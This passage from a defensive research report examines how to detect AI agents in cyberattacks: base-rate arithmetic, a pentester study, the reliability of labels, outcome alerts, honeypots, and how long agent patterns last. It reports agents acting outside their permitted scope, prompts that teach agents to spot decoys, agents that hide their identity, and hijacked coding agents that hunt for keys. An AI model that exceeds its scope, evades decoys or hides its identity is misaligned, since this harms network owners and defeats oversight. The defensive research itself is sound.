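The same evidence is nearly worthless at the first base rate and fairly convincing at the second. A defender therefore gains a lot by first narrowing the search, for example to sessions that have already used a stolen password, and then looking for signs of an agent.

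The 89% is too optimistic because real indicators are not independent. An agent loop tends to produce all three patterns together, whether the agent is attacking a database or repairing a build. Suppose a company wants to find hostile agents, and its own coding agents account for 4% of the sessions that don't come from hostile agents. Assume that every agent, hostile or harmless, shows all three patterns, and that each pattern independently appears in 1% of the remaining sessions.

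If each pattern appears in about 5% of the sessions that aren't attacks, each has a likelihood ratio of about 20. If all three appear together in just over 4% of those sessions, nearly all of them from coding agents, the combined likelihood ratio is about 25, not 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, a session with all three patterns then has about a 2.4% chance of being one.

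The defender needs evidence that separates hostile agents from harmless ones. More signs that the actor is an AI agent wouldn't help, because they would only rule out the few remaining people and scripts.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models trained to recognise malicious commands from attackers who use tools already present on a computer. The researchers found far more false positives than expected and traced the problem to the low base rate of malicious commands. They preferred to give analysts more false alarms rather than risk missing real attacks, which is practical only if the analysts can keep up.

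Large security companies deal with rare attacks by filtering in stages. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes two weeks of data containing 11.8 trillion events. Successive detectors and filters reduced these to 81,573 serious alerts, or about one for every 145 million events. Analysts then found a password-stealing campaign among those alerts.

Harmless behaviour also changes after somebody writes a detection rule. Axelsson warned against rules that benign activity could trigger, including activity "perhaps not even known at the time of making the policy". Sophos has a rule, more than five years old, that detects a text-formatting trick attackers used to disguise commands in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. Coding agents now write PowerShell in a similar style, so Sophos has had to tighten the rule.

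### People who attack with an agent's help

The calculations above assume that a session either has an agent or doesn't. *Beyond Automation* gives the best picture of the cases in between. Its researchers recruited 40 penetration testers and matched them in pairs, mainly by experience. One member of each pair could use Claude Code, running on the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model, and the other could use no language model. Each had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a company network. The researchers also ran the same agent alone against the network once.

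| | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | One agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 5.6 on average | 15.3 on average | 22 |
| Found a flaw on an internal machine | 3 people | 13 people | No |
| Went outside the permitted scope | 2 people | 15 people | Yes |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The assisted testers made similar choices. Twelve of the 13 who got inside entered through the same finance application. Two of the three unassisted testers who got inside broke through a network gateway instead, and none of the assisted testers succeeded that way. A defender who had learned to recognise this agent's preferred route might therefore have attributed 12 people's sessions to the same attacker. But the study used only one network and one model, so the application may simply have been the easiest way in.

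The testers intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight or nine minutes per tester. About 65% of these interventions left the agent on its current path, often because the tester was approving a proposal or supplying information. Another 31% switched the agent to a different path.

Some of those switches mattered a lot. One tester saw the agent stall on a content management system and sent it back to the finance application, which it used to reach the internal network. When the agent worked alone, it kept exploring the content management system and never reached the internal network. In the target's logs, the tester's switch would look just like an agent abandoning a dead end on its own.

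This makes it hard to classify a session by who chose the next step. All 20 assisted testers began by giving the agent the whole task, then took back some of the decisions. Sharing decisions this way seems to be common. The researchers also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 159 had used language models for it in the previous year. Of those 159, 87% said a person still had to intervene at least sometimes. Nearly all the responses came from mainland China, and criminals may work differently.

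The study didn't measure retries, verification rates or the timing of commands at the target, and it didn't have analysts sort the sessions. But it suggests that a detector trained on agents acting alone and unaided people would encounter many sessions that fit neither group.

Authorised testing is also a problem because a contractor's behaviour may look the same to the client as a criminal's. The 15 assisted testers who went out of scope had permission to attack only some systems. In one run, the tester specified the permitted networks, but the agent began testing others. The owner of those networks would see an unauthorised intrusion, even though the tester had no hostile intent.

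Attackers and authorised testers also sometimes use the same tools. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) points out that ARTEX, a framework criminals and espionage groups have used, is also a penetration-testing agent. Recognising it in a log therefore doesn't show whether its operator has permission.

A false alarm could be harmful if the defender retaliates. David reports that the security firm NebuSec built seven honeypots that run NebuSec's code inside ARTEX's container, and that six of them succeeded in 33 of 36 laboratory runs. A company that deployed such a trap could end up running code on its own contractor's machine. Checking the contractor's agreed network addresses and testing dates would be a much safer way to tell a contractor from an attacker.

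### How do researchers know that a session was an agent?

Researchers need sessions whose true source they know to measure how well an indicator works. Sessions found in the wild often get the label "AI-driven" because they show quick corrections, changing tools or careful checks, so using them to prove that agents behave this way is circular. Candela's session is one example, since it was attributed to an agent based on its behaviour.

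Suppose 100 agents attack a company and 40 of them correct errors quickly. If analysts recognise only those 40 as agents, every agent in their data will correct errors quickly. They may classify the other 60 as human. Since none of those 60 corrects errors quickly, this would make quick correction look rarer among people than it is. Both mistakes exaggerate how well quick correction distinguishes agents from people.

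Sophos' *AI Security 2026* describes an attacker it calls STAC6994, which used about a dozen AI agents to develop malware and test it against security products, with people reviewing the work. Sophos knew about the agents because it could examine a device that still held the development system. It found no sign of AI in the finished malware, so a victim would probably have had no reason to suspect AI involvement. Sophos says AI assistance often leaves no trace in telemetry and suspects that it's more common than any vendor can show.

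The way a visitor identifies itself isn't reliable either. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that bots testing stolen passwords at one online marketplace made 414,210 visits while posing as an AI agent. It also describes a real AI agent that identified itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

Some labels are much better than others. This ranking is by how certain the label is, not by how realistic the behaviour is.

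| Basis for the label | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled run | Erdem's 400 attacks on a decoy server | The target and instructions may be unrealistic |
| Attacker's exposed records | Unit 42's session logs; STAC6994's development system | Careful attackers may leave none |
| Admission by the agent's owner | OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion | The owner decides what to publish |
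| Behaviour at the target | Candela's session; JADEPUFFER | The label may depend on the pattern under study |

Planted instructions fall between the last two rows. They avoid the worst circularity because they don't test for pivots or verification steps, but people can follow them too, as probably happened in one of the eight Palisade cases.

Cable and colleagues found the three attempts to exploit public data sites in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses. They linked two of the three to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own, based on shared targets, methods and timing. OpenAI's confirmation is strong evidence about that group, but the link to the two attempts is an inference. Cable and colleagues grade their evidence by confidence and are less sure about similar activity from November 2025, which was simpler and had fewer connections to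 the known agents.

A good validation set would start with controlled runs by hostile agents, harmless agents, unaided people and assisted people. Researchers could then use exposed logs and confirmed incidents to test whether the results hold in real attacks. Sessions labelled only by behaviour would help researchers find new patterns to test, but not estimate how well those patterns work.

### Alerting on outcomes

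Several security companies recommend avoiding the question of who or what is acting. Elastic advises defenders to look for four outcomes: a server program starting something unexpected, such as a command shell or a downloader; the collection of credentials; unusual use of credentials; and a new or AI-related program connecting to an unusual destination. Defenders then use signs of an agent as context for these alerts.

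Elastic would keep the alerts on even when an approved coding agent caused the activity. This makes sense because attackers can take over approved agents. Griggs's *Commanding attention* describes a supply-chain attack in which the attacker instructed AI command-line tools to search for cryptocurrency wallets and private keys. A company that ignored everything its coding agents did would miss that search.

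Griggs tested Claude Code on Linux and found nothing special about its telemetry. The useful evidence included which process had started which and whether either had touched sensitive files. Griggs also points out that the same prompt can lead to very different actions depending on the agent's tools. A detection rule that matches one exact chain of actions could therefore work in one company and fail in another.

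Outcome rules still produce false alarms. Credential access was the largest category of blocked activity in Sophos' data and is also one of Elastic's four outcomes. But a company may well want to know that a coding agent is reading saved passwords, even if nobody meant harm. Sophos suggests adjusting some rules for known harmless agents and keeping others because the action is risky whoever performs it. The analyst then has to decide whether the action was allowed, which is usually easier than deciding whether a model chose it.

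Decoy resources can give a clearer signal. A company might plant a password, a storage folder or a user account that nobody has any reason to touch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of intruders touch it but only one in 100,000 harmless sessions does. The likelihood ratio is 30,000, so with one intrusion per 1,000 sessions, about 97% of alerts would be real intrusions. One indicator that harmless sessions almost never trigger can therefore be more useful than three weaker ones.

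Coding agents can reduce this advantage by exploring places that employees would ignore. If they raised the rate of harmless alerts to one in 1,000 sessions, only about 23% of alerts would come from real attacks. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026) acknowledges that a company's approved agents will trip a decoy sooner or later. Tracebit, which sells decoys, also sells a product that steers approved agents away from them and labels alerts that involve AI. The label can't show whether someone has hijacked an approved agent, so it isn't enough reason to close an investigation.

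Tracebit argues that attack agents are especially likely to touch decoys because they try everything within reach, whereas a careful person might hesitate. In its own tests, however, the rate of full compromise fell from 20% to 3% when it hinted to an AI attacker that deception might be present. The drop helps the defender, but it makes Tracebit's argument less certain, because an agent that suspects a trap may also touch fewer decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites research by Xie and colleagues in which attack agents could skip machines they suspected were honeypots.

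In *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab*, a demonstration by another decoy vendor, Schoenhentz (2026) had Claude Code attack a practice network that contained a honeypot. The agent's first scan reached the honeypot, and a script added the agent's address to the firewall's block list. The agent was following instructions to begin by scanning the network, and any person or program doing the same would have triggered the block. The demonstration is a good example of a fast response, but it doesn't show that decoys catch agents more often than they catch people.

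All of this advice comes from companies with a commercial interest in it. Elastic's article promotes its own detection rules, and the two decoy vendors report their own tests of the kind of product they sell. The case for outcomes and decoys follows from the base-rate calculation, but claims about how well a particular product performs rest on the vendors' tests. None of these vendors has published a comparison using labelled sessions from hostile agents, harmless agents and people.

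Signs of an agent are most useful once an alert has made an intrusion likely. If someone uses a planted password and the same session shows rapid corrections across several machines, the responder has good reason to revoke credentials immediately and look for parallel sessions. The same corrections on a developer's laptop, with no other alert, usually wouldn't justify a response.

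## Whether the patterns last as agents improve

Most measurements so far come from models that newer ones have already replaced. Whether an indicator will outlast the next few releases probably depends on why agents produce it. Some patterns result from mistakes that a better model would avoid. Others result from how the model, the agent loop and the harness work. Still others come from the task itself, since any intruder has to explore the target and test access.

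| Cause | Examples | Prediction as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Malformed commands, forgotten passwords, invented credentials | Fades, except near the limit of the model's ability |
| Construction | Quick tool changes after errors, pauses while the model writes, harness time limits | Lasts while developers build agents this way, but the details change with each release |
| Task | Scanning, identity checks, password tests | Lasts, but people and scripts do the same |

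These predictions are inferred from how agents work, and nobody has tested them directly. If they are right, the mistakes that look least like a skilled person's work are the most likely to disappear, while the patterns most certain to last are ones that people and scripts also show. Construction is the best compromise for defenders because it can separate agents from people even when the agent is competent.

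Some patterns have more than one cause. An agent may repeat a successful action because it forgot the result, or because another agent was doing the same job in parallel. Better memory would prevent only the repetition caused by forgetting. Permanent storage might also have stopped the Hugging Face intruders from leaving their encryption key in their logs, even with the same model.

Mistakes may also disappear from logs more slowly than error rates suggest, because better agents attempt longer jobs. If each action goes wrong with probability e, the chance of at least one error in n actions is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. That is 64% for 20 actions at a 5% error rate and 63% for 100 actions at a 1% error rate. A defender looking for a single malformed command would do about equally well in both cases, but an error in the longer job would be weaker evidence of an AI agent, because a careful person could easily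 make one mistake in 100 commands too.

### Mistakes across model generations

Yu and colleagues came closest to a direct test by running GPT-4.1 and the later GPT-5.1 on the same 20 targets in the same three systems. They ran each model 60 times in each system. The table shows their percentages as numbers of runs, with GPT-4.1 before the arrow and GPT-5.1 after it. The last three columns count only failed runs.

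| System | Valid successes | Repeated something that had failed | Misused a tool | Wrongly judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 4 → 15 | 29 → 37 | 15 → 20 | 18 → 3 |
| PentestAgent | 6 → 19 | 41 → 16 | 20 → 12 | 26 → 17 |
| EnIGMA | 13 → 12 | 40 → 31 | 26 → 23 | 38 → 43 |

With the stronger model, valid successes across all three systems doubled from 23 to 46 out of 180 runs. Failed runs with repeated mistakes fell from 110 to 84, and those with a wrong judgement of success fell from 82 to 63. Tool misuse barely changed. The totals fit the prediction that weakness fades, but the results for individual systems often don't. PentestGPT repeated itself in more runs, and EnIGMA solved no more tasks than before. Yu and colleagues suggest that once EnIGMA commits to the wrong part of a target, its repair loop keeps refining the same bad idea.

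The counts come from the agents' own records, so they overstate what a victim would see. A tool that fails on the attacker's machine may never send anything to the target.

Deng and colleagues found that the choice of harness mattered less with a better model. On their web challenges, the five systems completed between 27% and 39% of tasks with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. They argue that many harness features only compensated for older models' short memories and poor knowledge of tools. The systems may still behave differently even though their success rates converged.

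They also argued that better models alone would not remove failures of planning and memory. When they changed the harness to give agents an estimate of how difficult each path was, the rate of these failures fell from 58% to 27%. In August, *MazeRunner* (2026) still listed forgotten credentials, promising paths dropped too early and broken exploit code among the ways agents fail. The problems hadn't vanished, but this list can't show whether they were becoming rarer.

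More recent models have done much better on long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated 8 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. For software tasks more generally, AISI estimates from METR's results that the same measure has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

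AISI also runs successive models through the same 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. An agent that regularly forgot its passwords would struggle to do that, so these results count against the idea that planning and memory failures will persist regardless of the model. They don't settle the question, because AISI reports how many steps a model completed but not how many mistakes it made. The network also had no active defenders, and each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so a model could waste a lot of work and still finish.

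Results under a tight token limit are better evidence of efficiency. AISI's narrower test suite has six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, and it allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, which it presumably couldn't have done if it had used most of its tokens on dead ends.

Agents are therefore probably making fewer mistakes for a given amount of progress. No published study seems to have tracked how the indicators in a target's logs change from one model generation to the next.

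### Are models becoming more alike?

If a target has one most efficient route, strong agents might all learn to find it, and the differences between them would shrink. Earlier penetration-testing agents imitated expert demonstrations, but He and colleagues describe how developers have begun to train agents with rewards for results that a program can check, which could push different models towards the same habits. But He and colleagues also report that agents trained this way can discover undocumented attack strategies, which might make them look less like human testers.

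Current models still differ in at least one setting. Wang and colleagues used their LIDAR coding tests to tell apart 24 models, including four recent versions of GPT and three successive versions of GLM. It took a median of 25 groups of related features to account for 80% of the evidence in one harness and 31 in another, so a model could probably lose a few habits and remain recognisable. However, the tasks were small code repairs, which can be done in many reasonable ways and put little pressure on a model to be efficient.

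Persistent differences between versions can help defenders notice a new model, but what they learn about one version may not apply to the next. When Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR on unknown models, it seldom mistook them for known ones, even though it already had two other versions from each model's family for comparison. This suggests that one version's fingerprint usually doesn't fit other versions in its family. Even a single product name can cover more than one version, as with Mythos Preview, where AISI's better results came from a later version of the same model.

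### Agents that look for decoys

An operator can change an agent's behaviour by changing its prompt, without waiting for a better model. In the test mentioned earlier from *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a prompt describing the signs of a decoy raised correct identification of honeypots from 19% to 97%. The two versions of the attack agent differed only in their prompts. The test used three models and produced 1,544 attack reports. Agents given the description mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time.

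Signs of a honeypot appeared about equally often in the data for both versions of the prompt, so the agents with the ordinary prompt had the evidence but didn't conclude that they were in one. A honeypot that works today because agents aren't looking for one could stop working as soon as operators rewrite their agents' instructions.

That study used well-known open-source decoys, and researchers had already published ways to recognise them. New decoys can be much more effective. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, a defending model read each application's code and planned fake pages and credentials to suit it. Planning typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. Combined with a router that moved confirmed attackers to an isolated copy, the decoys cut the number of real applications that Claude Opus 4.8 compromised from 26 of 40 to 5. For the ARTEX framework,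 the number fell from 20 of 40 to none, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, it fell from 15 to none.

Telling the attackers to distrust convenient shortcuts didn't protect them. In five runs, ARTEX labelled one planted item a decoy while reporting another planted secret as genuine. Knowing the signs of a particular decoy seems far more useful to an attacker than knowing that decoys exist. The two studies used different agents and measured different outcomes, so this comparison is only suggestive. The defenders had developed their method on the 40 original applications, using observations of Opus 4.8, so the 20 new ones are the fairer test.

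Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide scan that found 7,605 honeypots (decoy systems), 27% of which had not been updated in the previous 31 months. An agent with old instructions could recognise the outdated ones for years.

If cheap models keep improving, more attackers could also gain a cost advantage over defenders. *Honeyval* (2026) tested honeypots that use a language model to write their replies. These honeypots kept most agents occupied for longer than a rule-based honeypot did, largely fooled them, and cost less to run than the attack in most pairings. The exceptions on cost were agents using a very efficient model. An agent can raise the defender's costs by writing one short program that sends many requests, because the honeypot has to call its model separately for each reply.

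### Why old patterns may stay in circulation

Attackers don't all move to the newest model. An open-weight model stays available once people have downloaded it, whatever its developer later decides. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated company network cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight.

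At those prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Opus. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network, but an attacker who tries thousands of targets may not mind. Patterns that come from agents' weaknesses may therefore last longest in cheap, indiscriminate attacks and disappear first from careful attacks on valuable targets. This is inferred from prices, and nobody has measured it. Defenders may not benefit from these weaknesses for long, because the gap between the leading closed models and the best free ones is narrow. If a mistake disappears from the closed models, the free ones might stop making it within about half a year.

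Hiding the patterns hampers an attack. Random delays slow it down, and an agent that suspects decoys has to pass up some real opportunities. Suspecting decoys hampers people too. In a study of 130 professional testers, cited by Cordeiro and colleagues, those warned about possible deception made less progress and expended more effort, even when they couldn't identify the decoys. Many attackers may not bother to hide the patterns while few defenders are looking for agents.

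Defenders can also update their methods. LIDAR reached 94% accuracy with nine reference samples per model and 95% with fifteen. Each sample consists of six short coding runs, so adding a model takes about 54 runs. Pasquini and colleagues' writing classifier is similarly easy to extend. They call deception a "depreciating asset" because each use of a technique makes it more widely known. They intend their automated trap design to keep up with new models and harnesses.

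All this updating requires the defender to run the attacker's software. That is easy with an open-weight model in a public harness. It is much harder with a leading closed model, which may refuse to carry out the simulated attacks, and impossible with a harness that only the attacker has.

### What could wear the patterns away

Harnesses may change faster than the models' habits do. He and colleagues describe four phases in the design of penetration-testing agents since 2023, starting with models that only gave advice, followed by models with tools, then teams of agents, and then models trained on the task. Even a minor release could break one of Pasquini and colleagues' rules for identifying harnesses, because the rules depend on default settings, and a developer might change a time limit for ordinary reasons without knowing the rule existed. Defenders can read the new settings of an open-source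 harness and repair the rule, but until they do, it may point to the wrong product.

The traps' lists of known false answers, which include many retired models, will also become outdated. As developers retire today's models, those names may become common false answers too. But some attackers will still be running downloaded copies of those models, so a trap that rejects the old names would reject some correct answers.

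An agent's instructions are the quickest thing to change. Telling agents to give a false name made their statements about their identity nearly worthless, though their writing style could still identify them. Wang and colleagues tested six models and found that instructions to hide or alter a model's identity had little effect on LIDAR. Its accuracy stayed at 100% in one harness and fell from 97% to 92% in another. These instructions concerned only the name. An operator could also tell an agent to work differently, for example to check every result or never to retry, but neither study tested whether a model can imitate another's working habits.

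A pattern can also persist in attacks but become less useful for detecting them. Suppose that 95% of attack agents change tools quickly after errors, and so do 5% of harmless sessions on a company's network. The likelihood ratio is 19. If the company's staff adopt coding agents and the share of harmless sessions showing the pattern rises to 30%, the ratio falls to about 3, even though the attackers haven't changed. Many indicators may lose their usefulness this way before better models stop producing them.

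Shibboleth traps and similar decoys have some protection against these changes because an intruder has to do revealing work to get credentials, which better models will still need. But a more capable agent might get credentials another way, or decide that the work the trap requires isn't worth doing.

### A test that would settle more

AISI already runs successive models on the same networks, which is a large part of the test that defenders need. The full test would also require keeping the targets' logs, recording sessions by people and scripts on the same networks, and scoring every session with detectors unchanged since the start.

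The targets should stay private, because later models may have seen the solutions to public ones. A survey by He and colleagues lists a benchmark study that detected 71 cases of memorisation and found that success dropped by 29% when they were removed. A model that remembers a solution explores less and makes fewer errors, which researchers could easily mistake for a general change in behaviour. Some targets should be too hard for today's best models, so that later models still fail sometimes and have to adapt.

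Each model should run in an old and a new release of the same harness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector built on the old model and old harness catches these shares of agent sessions:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 50% |
| New model | 75% | 45% |

Changing the model lowers the detector's score by 5 percentage points and changing the harness lowers it by 30, so the defender should worry mainly about harness releases. A test that always paired the new model with the new harness would show only the combined fall from 80% to 45%.

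The controls should include unaided people, people with AI assistants, conventional scripts, and harmless agents doing maintenance work. New volunteers should take part in each round, because people's habits change too. Half the agent runs should use a plain prompt, and the other half should use a prompt with instructions to be cautious and watch for decoys.

Before the first new model arrives, the researchers should publish their detectors and fix the thresholds, for instance so that each detector wrongly flags 1% of sessions without an agent. They should then report detection and false alarm rates separately for every group. Stronger agents may finish in fewer steps and leave less evidence, so the researchers should score both whole sessions and the first 50 events.

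Researchers should score the frozen detectors before retraining them with a fixed allowance, such as ten labelled runs per new model. If retraining restores most of the lost accuracy, regular retraining could keep a detector useful. If it doesn't, the pattern itself has probably disappeared.

The agent runs would be affordable. Measuring a detection rate near 80% to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 independent runs, which would cost about $21,000 with Claude Opus 4.6 or $300 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the prices AISI gives. But repeated runs on one target tend to resemble each other, so the researchers would also need many different targets. The hardest part would probably be finding skilled volunteers willing to spend a day on them.
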